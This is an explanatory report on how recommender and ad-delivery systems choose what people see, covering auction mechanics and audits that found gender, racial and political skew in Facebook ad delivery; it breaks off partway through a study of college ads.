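# Visibility and Ranking Choices as Consequential Actions of AI Systems

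## What ranking and delivery systems choose

Ranking and delivery systems are software that chooses which posts, ads, job listings, search results and news sources a person sees, and in what order. Social media feeds, search engines, shopping sites and online advertising all use them. Ranking means ordering candidate items by a score, so people see the top items and never see most of the rest.

When an employer turns down a woman who applied for a job, she knows who refused her, when, and perhaps why. She can show the refusal to a lawyer or compare notes with other applicants. If a platform shows the job ad to other people but not to her, she has no refusal to show anyone and doesn't know there was a job to miss. Nobody at the employer or the platform considered her by name. Unless she hears of the job some other way, she doesn't get it, just as if she had applied and been refused.

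### From everything available to one screen

Companies keep many details of these systems secret, but the broad design is public. In *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), Thorburn, Bengani and Stray pieced it together from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found much the same steps on all the big platforms.

The system starts with everything it could show, such as every post by a user's friends or every video on the site. Automated filters remove items that break the platform's rules. The pool can still contain billions of items, according to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), so a fast, fairly crude model first narrows it to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates. A larger model then scores each candidate for this user at that moment, and the system sorts them by score. Finally, the system adjusts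 the list, for example by removing repeats, spreading out posts by the same author and inserting ads.

In most feeds the score is a weighted sum of predictions about what the user will do. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, reproduces an illustrative formula from Thorburn and colleagues. Leaving aside its terms for viewing time and its penalties for fake accounts, low-quality news and clickbait, it comes to this:

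Score = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share)

P(like) is the predicted probability that this user will like this post, and P(comment) and P(share) are defined the same way. A post with a 10% chance of a like, 2% of a comment and 1% of a share scores 0.10 + 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.26. Another post with a 5% chance of a like, 1% of a comment and 3% of a share scores 0.05 + 0.03 + 0.30 = 0.38, so it ranks higher. The probabilities come from data on past behaviour. The company chooses the weights, which it can set by hand or let software tune toward a larger goal, such as keeping users from leaving. If the weight on shares were 1 instead of 10, the first post would rank higher.

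Systems that look quite different to the user follow the same outline. Meta explains in its description of the *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, that the system gathers posts from the accounts a person follows, cuts them to about 700 with a lightweight model, and calculates a relevance score for about 500. For advertising, Meta (2024) described a first stage that narrows tens of millions of ads to a few thousand, from which larger models choose the ones a person will see. Search systems can match items to a query as well as to a person. Google says its index contains hundreds of billions of webpages and other items. A page must be in that index before it can rank, and Google does not guarantee that it will crawl, index or serve any page, even one that follows all its guidelines.

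Most exclusion therefore happens early. Meta's first stage removes more than 99.9% of ads, and the larger models never score them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* argues that in feeds, too, the rules for selecting candidates can greatly affect what users see, although public debate about "the algorithm" usually concerns only the ranking model.

Even a better system would have to leave things out, because there isn't room to show everything. When a user opens X's main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, according to *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026), which examined code the company released in 2025. A screen holds a handful of posts, and a patient reader might scroll through a few dozen. The social network Bluesky typically loads 10 or 30 at a time, according to *Paper Skygest* (2026), a study of a feed that recommends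 academic papers there. If a reader of X stopped after 30 posts, they would miss more than 98% of the candidates, which the software had already selected from a larger pool.

A post's position in the feed matters even among the posts that load. *Paper Skygest* found that the rate at which users liked or reposted a post depended strongly on how high it appeared. The share of attention an item can expect, given its place in a ranking, is usually called exposure. *CoSimRec* (Li, Shao and Lyu, 2026) cautions that showing someone an item does not establish that it persuaded or harmed them.

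Attention is limited, so showing one item means leaving out another. Every platform does this, even a well-run one, so leaving something out isn't much of a complaint by itself. A complaint needs to be about which items the system left out, for whom, and by what rule.

### Who could see an ad, and who does

Advertising distinguishes targeting from delivery. Targeting is the advertiser's choice of who may see an ad, such as adults within 50 miles of Chicago or people on an uploaded list of past customers. Everyone who fits the description is part of the eligible audience. Delivery is the platform's choice of which of those people are shown the ad.

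An advertiser can target everybody and still reach a lopsided group. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Discrimination through optimization* by buying ads on Facebook and tracking where they were delivered. For years, worry about discrimination in online ads had centred on targeting, with good reason. In 2016, ProPublica reporters managed to run housing ads on Facebook that explicitly excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities".

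That lopsidedness is called skew, a difference in make-up between the people who saw an item and the people who could have seen it. If women are half of an ad's eligible audience but a fifth of its viewers, the ad is skewed toward men. The term describes an outcome without implying a particular cause or that anybody did wrong.

Skew can be measured by counting impressions or reach. An impression is one showing of an item to one person, and the same person can account for many. Reach is the number of different people who saw the item at least once. IAB's *Anatomy of Reach in Video Advertising* (2025), a guide from the online advertising industry's trade body, divides impressions by reach to get the average number of times each person saw the ad.

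Counting impressions instead of reach, the number of people who saw an ad, can reverse a finding. Suppose a platform shows an ad six times to each of 100 women and once to each of 200 men. Women account for 600 of the 800 impressions, but men are two-thirds of the people reached. Reach seems the more natural measure for a job ad, since a sixth showing adds little to the first, but platforms and auditors don't always report it. It is also harder to measure accurately, because someone who sees the same ad on a phone, a laptop and a television can count as three people unless the measuring company links the devices. Social platforms can link them more easily because their users log in.

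### Amplified relative to what?

For posts and news, people more often talk about amplification, which means showing an item more often than a stated baseline would, though they often leave the baseline unstated. In *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022) reviewed proposed laws and other definitions and found three meanings: wider reach than some other design would have given, plain distribution, and showing users things they didn't ask for or can't see the reasons for. They judged the word too ambiguous for legislation.

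The usual baseline is a feed that shows the newest posts first. The best-known use of it came from inside Twitter, now X, which kept a random control group on the old chronological feed when it introduced a ranked timeline in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) compared the reach of politicians' posts among users with the ranked timeline and among nearly two million daily active accounts without personalised ranking. In six of the seven countries studied, the ranked timeline amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left.

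Outsiders have no such control group, so they have to construct their own baseline. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), each test account (an account that researchers run to record what a platform shows it) browsed both the ranked and chronological feeds on X, so it served as its own comparison. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) instead uses the timelines of politically balanced test accounts as its baseline. If an author has a weighted count of 19 appearances per 1,000 posts in the timelines of left-leaning accounts and 9 in those of balanced accounts, the amplification is (19 + 1) / (9 + 1) − 1, or 100%. This measures how much X's treatment of left-leaning accounts differs from its treatment of balanced ones, not whether either group sees more of the author than it would in a chronological feed. Both studies report "amplification"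 on X, but their percentages aren't comparable because the baselines differ.

Chronological order is not neutral either. It rewards accounts that post constantly, and it has no defence against spam. It also preserves the effects of earlier favouritism, as a small simulation in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay shows. The simulation has 100 identical accounts, and for 50 rounds the ranking gives some of them an unearned boost. In each round, users follow some of the accounts they see. The essay then measures amplification over the next five rounds as a ratio to the chronological feed, so 1 means no amplification. If the boost continues at a low level during those rounds, the favoured accounts score below 1, as if the platform were suppressing them. Even with a very large boost, they score barely above 1. This happens because many users already follow the favoured accounts by then,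 so the chronological feed used as the baseline is already full of their posts.

Amplification can still be a useful idea, but a figure for it means little until the reader knows the baseline it was measured against.

Most of the evidence on skew and amplification comes from external audits, which are tests of a system by people who do not run it. Auditors usually work from outputs alone. They buy ads and read the delivery statistics, set up test accounts, collect pages automatically, or ask volunteers to share what they see. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which inspected source code, and that one did not concern a recommender system. Auditors can show that a system treats groups differently, but it is hard to tell why from outputs alone. Reading code can reveal a system's mechanisms but leave their effects unclear. X's code release left out the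 ranking models and the live settings, so Bekavac and Mayer could list the mechanisms but could not tell how strongly any of them affects what people see.

### Discrimination by purpose and by effect

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race or sex, that the law forbids as a basis for certain choices. Which traits are protected depends on the statute. Title VI of the US Civil Rights Act, which covers programmes that receive federal money, lists race, colour and national origin. US law also prohibits discrimination in advertising for housing, jobs and credit, which is why auditors often test those ads.

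Intentional discrimination means treating people differently because of a trait such as race. A landlord who tells a platform not to show an ad to Black users discriminates intentionally, even if the motive is money rather than dislike.

Discrimination by effect, which American lawyers call disparate impact, does not require a discriminatory purpose. If a rule that mentions no protected trait falls much harder on one group, whoever applies the rule may have to justify it. When delivery software does not use anyone's sex but still shows a job ad mostly to men, disparate impact is ordinarily the claim that fits.

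That claim has been weakening in the United States. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as they could, as the law firm Cooley explains in *DOJ Ends Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VI, Narrowing Civil Rights Enforcement*. The Justice Department dropped it from its Title VI rules, and the health department did the same in July 2026, as the care providers' association LeadingAge reported in *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*. In April 2026 the consumer finance regulator finalised a rule removing it under the federal credit law, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB’s Final Rule* (2026).

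Housing is different so far. The housing department proposed to withdraw its disparate impact regulation, with comments due in February 2026, but Spencer Fane's *HUD Moves to Dismantle Its Disparate Impact Framework* explains that withdrawal would leave the doctrine to the courts, not abolish it. In May 2026, Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* said that many mortgage lenders still faced a real risk under the Fair Housing Act, and that state laws recognising disparate impact claims remain in force.

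### The duties that come with a decision

When an organisation makes an explicit decision about someone, certain duties tend to apply. A responsible party has to answer for the decision. The person can often get reasons and has some way to contest the result. The organisation or a regulator can check the decisions for discrimination. These duties vary a good deal. For instance, a US lender must give reasons for refusing credit, while an employer who rejects an applicant usually need not.

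Explicit decisions carry duties to name a responsible party, give reasons, check for discrimination, and provide a way to contest the outcome. These duties developed around events that somebody knows about. When a ranking leaves a person out, there is no such event, and rankings leave out too many people for anyone to write a letter about each case. Yet across a million people, the results can be as lopsided as those of any hiring policy, and the people who lose out are the least able to notice. It may also matter greatly whether the missing item was a job ad or a stranger's holiday photo. Should a ranking outcome carry the same duties as an explicit decision?

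## How an ad auction skews who sees an ad

An ad auction can cause a job ad aimed at both men and women to reach almost only men, even if no one at the employer or the platform wants that.

### One slot, one winner

Each time a person opens Facebook or Instagram and there is room for an ad, Meta's software holds an auction among the ads whose targeting includes that person. It scores each ad, and the ad with the highest score appears. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) give the formula in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*:

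Total value = advertiser bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the platform's prediction of how likely a person is to do what the advertiser wants, such as click the ad. The quality score is an estimate of how good the ad's text and images are. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta choose the bid for each person. Meta's machine learning therefore controls all three numbers, and the advertiser doesn't see any of them.

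Suppose a job ad bids 1.00 per click and has a quality score of 0.005. The platform predicts that a man will click with probability 0.03 and a woman with probability 0.01. The best rival ad is worth 0.020 in every auction. The job ad's scores are:

For a man: 1.00 × 0.03 + 0.005 = 0.035

For a woman: 1.00 × 0.01 + 0.005 = 0.015

The job ad wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. A threefold difference in predicted click rates excludes women entirely because each auction is for one slot and has only one winner. Even if the predictions are accurate, the one woman in a hundred who would have clicked on the ad never sees it.

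With these numbers, any bid above 0.50 wins the auctions to reach men, but only a bid above 1.50 wins the auctions to reach women. An advertiser who bids between 0.50 and 1.50 therefore reaches only men.

Real auctions vary more, because rivals come and go and the prediction differs from person to person. If the best rival's value were equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.040, the job ad would win 87.5% of its auctions for men and 37.5% of those for women. With as many auctions for women as for men, 70% of its impressions would go to men, which is closer to what auditors find.

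The job ad can also end up reaching only men when the platform predicts the same click rate for everybody. Suppose that rate is 0.03, which gives the ad a score of 0.035 in every auction. Shops compete hard for women's attention, so the best rival ad scores 0.040 in an auction for a woman and 0.020 in an auction for a man. The job ad therefore wins only the auction for the man. A slightly higher bid of 1.20 would raise its score to 0.041 and win both.

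An ad can fail to reach women because the platform predicts they will ignore it (predicted relevance) or because other advertisers have bid up the price of reaching them (market effects). The delivery statistics an advertiser gets look the same in both cases, so telling the causes apart takes experiments.

### When some people cost more to reach

The best-known evidence for market effects comes from *Algorithmic Bias?* (Lambrecht and Tucker, 2019). Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). They ran a simple Facebook ad, with a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers", aimed at men and women over 18 in 191 countries. The website offered at most $0.20 per click, but raised that limit, to no more than $0.60, in 29 countries where too few people were seeing the ad.

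Facebook showed the ad about 2.53 million times to men and 1.98 million times to women. The gap was widest among people aged 35 to 44, where men got 45% more impressions than women. Women who saw the ad tended to see it more times than men did, so the gap in the number of people reached was larger than the gap in impressions.

Lambrecht and Tucker examined the obvious explanations for why the ad reached fewer women than men. Women made up 54% of Facebook's users in the United States and were more active there than men, so they weren't scarce. The gap was no larger in countries where fewer women worked or went to school, which counts against the idea that the software had picked up local prejudice. Women who saw the ad also clicked on it more often than men did, 0.167% of the time against 0.131%.

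They conclude from the click rates that the software had not learned that women were less interested. The click rates don't quite show this, because the women who saw the ad were not a random sample. If the ad had to beat more valuable rivals to reach a woman, it would have reached mainly the women with the highest predicted click rates, who would click a lot even if the average woman would not. A small survey gives their conclusion some independent support, since 75 men and 77 women rated themselves about equally likely to click.

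The remaining explanation is price. Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook used to suggest to advertisers for each group. The average suggested bid was 45 cents, and bids for women were about 5 cents higher than those for men, with the largest premium among women aged 25 to 44. This may be because women's clicks are worth more to shops. At a separate online retailer, women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men to put something in the basket. A shop can therefore afford to pay more for a woman's click, and a careers website with a fixed limit loses more of those auctions. The website paid almost the same per click for both sexes, about 12 cents, as would be expected if it lost the more expensive auctions.

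Similar ads on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter also went more often to men. On Instagram, women got 1,560 of 11,155 impressions. Men clicked more often there, so predicted relevance may have added to the skew. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence about rival bids "suggestive rather than conclusive" because they tested one ad and could not see the auctions.

The obvious remedy is to run separate campaigns for men and women and spend whatever it takes to reach equal numbers. When the researchers tried this, Facebook refused the ads because its rule against discrimination did not let advertisers target a job ad at one sex. They also doubt that publishing the code would have helped, since a regulator reading it would have found a program designed to keep advertisers' costs down.

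Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running the same ad on Facebook with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, several times at each level, and changing nothing else. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets and under 45% at high budgets. The correlation between budget and the share of men was −0.88 when the ads targeted all US users and −0.73 when they targeted lists of people drawn from random phone numbers (−1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). An advertiser with a small budget may therefore reach fewer women because it is outbid, whatever the ad is about.

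### When the content steers the ad

Ali and colleagues found swings much larger than ten percentage points when they varied the ad itself. They spent over $8,500 in total on hundreds of ads. To keep market effects out of the comparison, they ran the ads in each experiment at the same time, with the same budget and targeting. Rival advertisers may well have been paying more to reach women that day, but that would have pushed every ad in the experiment toward men, so it can't explain why one ad went to men and another to women.

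The researchers first ran ads about stereotypically male and female interests. An ad about bodybuilding went to an audience that was over 75% men, and one about cosmetics to an audience that was over 90% women, though both targeted the same list of US adults, drawn from random phone numbers without regard to sex. When the researchers removed everything but the web link, the audience was 48% men for the bodybuilding ad and 40% men for the cosmetics ad. Putting back the text and headline made little difference, but putting back the picture restored nearly the whole gap.

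The skew was there from the start of each run, before the software had many results to learn from, which suggests that viewers' reactions didn't cause it. Reactions can skew an audience: if men click on a bodybuilding ad and women scroll past, the software can learn to show it to more men. In one experiment, the researchers swapped the two ads' pictures after six and a half hours. Within an hour the audiences had swapped too, although the rates at which men and women clicked had not changed significantly.

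Another test removed viewers' reactions altogether. Many image files can store a transparency value for each pixel. Ali and colleagues took five pictures that would stereotypically interest men and five that would stereotypically interest women, and made copies with the transparency set to 98%. Each file still contained the picture, but it looked like a blank white square on a screen. At 100%, Facebook's software rejected the files as duplicates. The researchers targeted some of the ads at themselves to check that viewers would see white squares.

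All the ads had the same headline, text and link. Among all US users, ads with "male" pictures reached about 60% men and ads with "female" pictures about 45%, and the results were much the same when the pictures were invisible. The difference between the two invisible sets was far too large to be chance, with a Z-score above 10, where 2.58 would have been significant at the 1% level. Nobody could tell the invisible pictures apart, so delivery can't have depended only on how people responded.

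People couldn't have been telling the pictures apart, so Facebook's software most likely classified each image automatically and used the result to predict who would be interested, before anyone had seen the ad. The experiment can't show how the classifier worked. It might have read the hidden data or picked up faint traces in the nearly white square.

The job ads made the study famous. The researchers advertised eleven kinds of work, from lumberjack to lawyer, and linked each ad to real listings on a job site. Each job had five versions of the ad, showing a white man, a white woman, a Black man, a Black woman or nobody, so that the result would not depend on a single photograph. The ads ran for 24 hours with clicks as the objective.

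Facebook reports viewers' sex to advertisers but not their race, so the researchers used location as a stand-in. They uploaded lists from North Carolina's public voter records, with only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from the others. They could then infer viewers' race from where Facebook reported that an ad had been seen. About 10% of showings fell outside these areas, so the race figures are estimates.

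The targeting was identical for every job ad. At the extremes, ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, ads for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female, and ads for taxi jobs reached one that was 75% Black. Audiences for housing ads skewed little by sex but a lot by race, ranging from 51% to over 72% Black. The ads with the whitest audiences were for cheap houses to buy, not luxury rentals.

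An unevenly split audience doesn't prove much by itself, because Black and white voters might use Facebook at different times, or the uploaded lists might match different numbers of accounts. The researchers ran a generic ad that linked only to Google alongside the housing ads, and it also reached a mostly Black audience. They therefore claim skew only where two ads with the same targeting, running at the same time, reached different mixes of people.

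The test established that Facebook's delivery software could produce very large skews on its own, even when an advertiser targeted everyone equally. But Ali and colleagues used only their own ads, on one platform, and they don't claim that lumber jobs in general reach 90% men. They also can't say which feature of a job ad produced its audience. The test didn't account for differences in who was qualified for each job, which later audits tried to do.

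The finding is from 2019, and ad systems have changed a good deal since. But when Imana and colleagues ran the same ads in 2025 with and without a correction Meta had introduced after 2019, the uncorrected versions were still skewed more than the corrected ones.

### Political ads and the price of persuasion

A cosmetics company may be happy for its ads to go mostly to women. But a political campaign often wants to reach people who don't already agree with it, and its ads will have the lowest predicted relevance for those people.

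Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Ad Delivery Algorithms*, spent about $13,700 running ads for Bernie Sanders, then a Democratic candidate for president, ads for Donald Trump, and neutral ads encouraging people to vote. All three targeted the same balanced lists of registered Democrats and Republicans in North Carolina. The audience was almost 70% Democrats for the Sanders ads, under 40% for the Trump ads, and 47% for the neutral ads.

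The effect did not appear when the lists contained campaign donors; the three ads reached much the same mix of people. The researchers could only guess that Facebook had too little information about the donors' politics to tell them apart.

The skew persisted when the researchers switched the campaign goal from clicks to reach and told Facebook to show each ad to a person at most once a week. They aimed the ads at people whom Facebook had labelled as likely to engage with conservative or liberal content. On the first day, showing the Sanders ad to conservatives cost $15.39 per thousand impressions, 40% more than the $10.98 for the Trump ad. After a week the Trump ad had reached 21,792 conservatives and the Sanders ad 17,964. Among liberals, the Trump ad cost more and reached fewer people. The neutral ad reached about 23,000 people in each group, so neither group was simply harder to find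 on Facebook.

The researchers also ran a political version of the invisible-picture test. They made three copies of an ad with an American flag and a call to register to vote. Anyone who clicked on a copy went to the same government page. But when Facebook's software visited the links to check them, the researchers' server sent it to the Trump campaign's website for one copy, the Sanders campaign's for another, and a voting information page for the third. Viewers saw identical ads, but delivery still split along party lines. Reaching the same number of conservatives cost up to 1.5 times as much with the copy that sent Facebook's software to the Sanders site.

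Under the formula, an ad with a low predicted score needs a higher bid to compete. Facebook told advertisers that it subsidised relevant ads, which could beat ads with higher bids. This makes sense for selling shoes, but in an election it makes winning over the other side's voters more expensive than rousing one's own.

Researchers ran these ads themselves, without a real campaign's history. Two later studies used parties' own accounts. For *The Cost of Reach*, Votta, Dobber and colleagues placed 135 identical ads for three Dutch parties during the 2022 municipal elections, with equal budgets and nine different target audiences. One party paid 9% to 11% less than the others to reach a thousand people. The researchers' prediction that parties would pay less to reach the audiences most relevant to them held only in some cases. Women, people aged 18 to 24 and people with less education cost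 more to reach.

Votta, Kruschinski and colleagues, in *United in Diversity, Divided by Algorithms?*, repeated the exercise during the 2024 European Parliament election with 30 parties in eight countries and 630 identical ads urging people to vote. Within a country, the same ad could cost one party 27% more than another, but the average difference was only 4%. The difference in price between reaching men and reaching women followed no consistent pattern, so the higher price for reaching women that Lambrecht and Tucker found may not hold for online advertising in general.

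The gaps are smaller than in the American tests, but the two designs measure different things. In the American tests, the message varied between ads. Here the ads were identical, so a party's price could depend on its account and audience but not on its message.

Other researchers have used Meta's public records of real campaigns, which cover far more ads but allow much less control. In *Systematic discrepancies in the delivery of political ads on Facebook and Instagram*, Bär, Pierri and colleagues (2023) analysed 81,549 ads from Germany's 2021 federal election. The far-right AfD got an average of 203 impressions per euro, compared with 36 for the Greens and 127 for all parties together. The parties chose different audiences, which may explain some of the gap. Green voters, for example, have above-average incomes and may be expensive to reach.

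To allow for such differences, the researchers trained a model to predict impressions per euro from what Meta discloses about each ad. The AfD got only 2.8 more impressions per euro than the model predicted, about 2% of the average. This result is also inconclusive, because the model's inputs included the party's name, so its predictions could already include much of any advantage the AfD had. The model also explained only about 40% of the variation in impressions per euro.

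The largest study of this kind, *Gender-based discrepancies in the algorithmic delivery of political ads on social media* (Bär, Corso and colleagues, 2026), examined over 110,000 ads from the 2024 European election in 25 countries, none of them targeted by sex. It measured the male share of each ad's viewers minus the female share. This difference was 6.2 percentage points higher for populist parties than for others, after adjusting for the ad's tone and images, its timing, the ages it targeted and the country. Each point added to the male share is also taken from the female share, so the male share was about 3 points higher, not 6 as the paper's abstract states. Compared with centrist parties, the difference was 7.0 points higher for the far right and 7.4 points lower for the far left.

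The pattern is consistent with the experiments, but the researchers acknowledge that their data can't establish that delivery caused it. They knew which ages and sexes a party had targeted but not which interests or places. A party that targeted people interested in motor racing, for example, would have reached more men even if Meta's software had not skewed delivery.

Worries about political ads have mostly led to limits on targeting. In 2019, Google said it would restrict how narrowly campaigns could aim election ads, so that more people would see them. Ali and colleagues warn that a broad audience gives the platform more choice over who sees an ad. The evidence is mixed on whether it also increases skew. In the test with invisible pictures, the gap between "male" and "female" images grew from about 4 points to about 15 when the audience grew from hundreds of thousands of people to all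 US users, and in the 2024 European test the parties' prices differed most when the ads had no particular target. But in the American political tests, the skew tended to be milder with larger audiences, perhaps because they included enough people on both sides whom Facebook's software rated as likely to be interested.

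## Separating bias from differences in qualification

In 2020 AlgorithmWatch, a European non-profit, advertised truck-driving jobs on Facebook. The ad reached 4,864 men and 386 women, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination*, so 93% of those who saw it were men. But most truck drivers are men. If far more men than women hold the licence or want the job, a system that targets likely applicants will show the ad mostly to men, which isn't obviously unfair to anyone.

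The objection also has legal weight. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) points out that US employment law lets advertisers prefer people with the qualifications a job requires. A platform could argue that its skewed audiences only reflect those qualifications. It could make the same argument about Ali and colleagues' ads for lumberjacks and cashiers.

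### Job ads that reached mostly one sex

The campaign group Global Witness ran job ads on Facebook in the UK in 2021 without targeting either sex. Men made up 96% of the people who saw the ad for mechanics and 75% of those who saw the one for pilots. Women made up 95% of the people who saw the ad for nursery nurses and 77% of those who saw the one for psychologists.

Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) describes similar tests in France and the Netherlands, as well as ads placed in India, Ireland, South Africa and the UK. The group asked Facebook to find people likely to click, and specified only that they be adults who lived in the country or had recently been there. According to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, the law firm Prakken d'Oliveira's account of the complaint that followed, Dutch women made up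 97% of the audience for a receptionist job ad, and Dutch men made up 96% of the audience for a mechanic job ad. The website Ekklesia reported that across the six countries, men made up 91% of the audience for ads for mechanics, and women made up 79% of the audience for ads for preschool teachers.

A shortage of one sex on Facebook can't explain why some Dutch job ads were shown so heavily to men and others so heavily to women. Differences in training might explain much of the split, because mechanics and receptionists need different skills. Some of the other figures are hard to interpret. In India, only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist ad were women, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*. That could be a skew toward men, or it could be roughly the share of women among Facebook's Indian users.

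Facebook said after the 2021 test that it was reviewing the findings and that its system tries to "serve people ads they will be most interested in." In 2023 Meta replied that it restricts targeting for job ads and does not let advertisers target them by gender. This doesn't answer the complaint, since Global Witness had not targeted by gender and the skew arose in delivery. Human rights bodies in the Netherlands and France later ruled against Meta in cases that grew out of these tests. Meta declined to comment on the Dutch ruling, Dotto reported in *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. It said of the French ruling, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to LexisNexis.

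### Two similar jobs at different employers

To answer the objection about qualifications, auditors need two jobs that the same people could do. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann used driving jobs at Domino's, which delivers pizza, and Instacart, which delivers groceries. The jobs have similar requirements, but their workforces differ. The researchers cite figures of 98% men among Domino's drivers and more than 50% women among Instacart's. (The Domino's figure comes from a British pay report, although the ads ran in North Carolina.)

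In a paired-ad audit, researchers run two ads side by side to the same audience, as Ali and colleagues did, so that rival bids and differences in who is online affect both. If the ads are for similar jobs, differences in qualifications should affect both too. For example, if the platform rates more men than women as qualified to drive, that should affect both ads for driving jobs.

The researchers therefore don't need to know how many women had a driving licence. If the Instacart ad reaches a larger share of women than the Domino's ad, something about the ads or the employers caused the difference. The researchers chose the jobs so that qualifications shouldn't explain it.

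Some gap will nearly always appear by chance. To judge whether it is too large for that, auditors calculate a Z-score, the gap divided by the amount it would typically vary by chance:

Z = (p₁ − p₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of women in the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the audiences, and p is the share of women in both audiences combined. Suppose 200 people see each ad. Women are 120 of the 200 who see the grocery ad (60%) and 90 of the 200 who see the pizza ad (45%). Combined, women are 210 of 400, or 52.5%, so:

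Z = (0.60 − 0.45) / √[0.525 × 0.475 × (1/200 + 1/200)] = 0.15 / 0.05 = 3.0

If the platform treated the ads alike, a Z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction would occur only about 5% of the time. A score of 3.0 is therefore good evidence of a real difference. With 40 viewers per ad and the same percentages, Z would be only 1.3, and the auditors could not rule out chance.

### Facebook and LinkedIn in 2021

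Imana and colleagues ran their job ads on Facebook and LinkedIn in February 2021. Besides the driver jobs, they advertised software engineering jobs at Netflix, where women held 35% of technical jobs, and at Nvidia, where the figure may have been as low as 14%. They also advertised sales jobs at a jeweller and a car dealership. Across the US, women were 62% of sales staff in jewellery shops and about 18% in car dealerships.

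Each ad had a budget of $50 and ran for up to a day. The ads showed company logos or offices instead of people, and the researchers asked the platforms to find users likely to act on each ad. They tested each pair on three audiences, which made nine comparisons per platform.

On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant skew in the expected direction. For example, the Domino's ad reached relatively more men than the Instacart ad, and the Netflix ad reached relatively more women than the Nvidia ad. The Z-scores for the sales jobs were 11 or more.

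These scores are calculated as if every impression came from a different person, so they overstate the evidence if people saw an ad repeatedly. But even if every viewer had seen the ad four times, the correct score would be about half the reported one. A score of 11 would fall to about 5.5, which is still well above the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The researchers then asked Facebook to show the ads to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine comparisons were still significant. An employer's decision to seek likely applicants may therefore increase the skew, but it can't be the only cause.

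On LinkedIn, eight of the nine comparisons found no significant skew. The exception was one of the sales job trials (Z = 2.15). The paper describes this skew as the opposite of what the researchers expected, but also reports that more women saw the jeweller's ad, which is what they expected. A skew in either direction may be due to chance, since nine independent tests at the 5% level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive when no skew exists.

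The LinkedIn test was also less sensitive. LinkedIn did not report viewers' sex, so the researchers inferred it from location, as Ali and colleagues had done for race. The ad's audience consisted of male voters from half of North Carolina's counties and female voters from the other half. But LinkedIn hid the location when two or fewer people in a county had seen the ad, which made 31% to 44% of impressions unusable in one set of trials.

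In that set, women accounted for 233 of the 474 impressions the researchers could classify for Domino's (49%) and 232 of 426 for Instacart (54%). The gap is in the expected direction, but Z is only about 1.6. With audiences of this size, a gap has to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant. The researchers could have missed a small skew on LinkedIn, but they would probably have detected one as large as Facebook's.

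### What the pairing leaves in

Paired ads address the part of the objection about who holds the licence, but not the part about who wants the job. A woman with no sales experience might be more interested in working at a jeweller's than at a car dealership, and Facebook's software might have predicted this correctly. Imana and colleagues would not accept that as a defence, because they argue that a skew unrelated to qualifications may be unlawful even if it gets the platform more clicks.

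Competition may not cancel out completely either. Suppose Facebook predicts that men and women will respond alike and that both will prefer the Instacart ad, so that it scores 0.045 in every auction and the Domino's ad scores 0.035. If the best rival ad scores 0.040 in auctions for women and 0.020 in auctions for men, the Instacart ad wins both and the Domino's ad wins only the auctions for men. The higher price of reaching women then produces a gender gap between the two ads' audiences, even though both ads faced the same rivals.

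This seems unlikely to explain the Facebook results, because the employer with more women would have needed the stronger ad in all three kinds of work. The possibility is still a reason to test several pairs.

### Ads for colleges

In *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) tested for racial skew on Meta. They again used North Carolina's voter records to tie race to location, for example by targeting only Black voters from the Raleigh area and only white voters from the Charlotte area.

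This can give wrong results if people travel, or if an ad appeals more to people in Raleigh than in Charlotte. The researchers discarded impressions from outside the chosen areas. They also repeated each test with the areas swapped, using white voters from Raleigh and Black voters from Charlotte. If location were causing the gap, the gap should have reversed.

They advertised for-profit and public colleges. Black students made up 25% of enrolment at for-profit colleges in the US and 14% at public ones. Former students of for-profit colleges tend to earn less and default on their loans more often than comparable students from other colleges, and some for-profit colleges have a history of marketing aggressively to racial minorities. The worry here is therefore that Black users see too many for-profit college ads.

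The researchers chose colleges that offered online degrees and admitted a large share of applicants, so that distance and admission requirements would matter less. One pair was Strayer University, a for-profit college where 79% of students were Black, and Colorado State University, where 7% were. The ads' headlines differed only in the college's name, and each ad showed a picture of the campus or a logo. Each audience contained 15,000 Black and 15,000 white voters.

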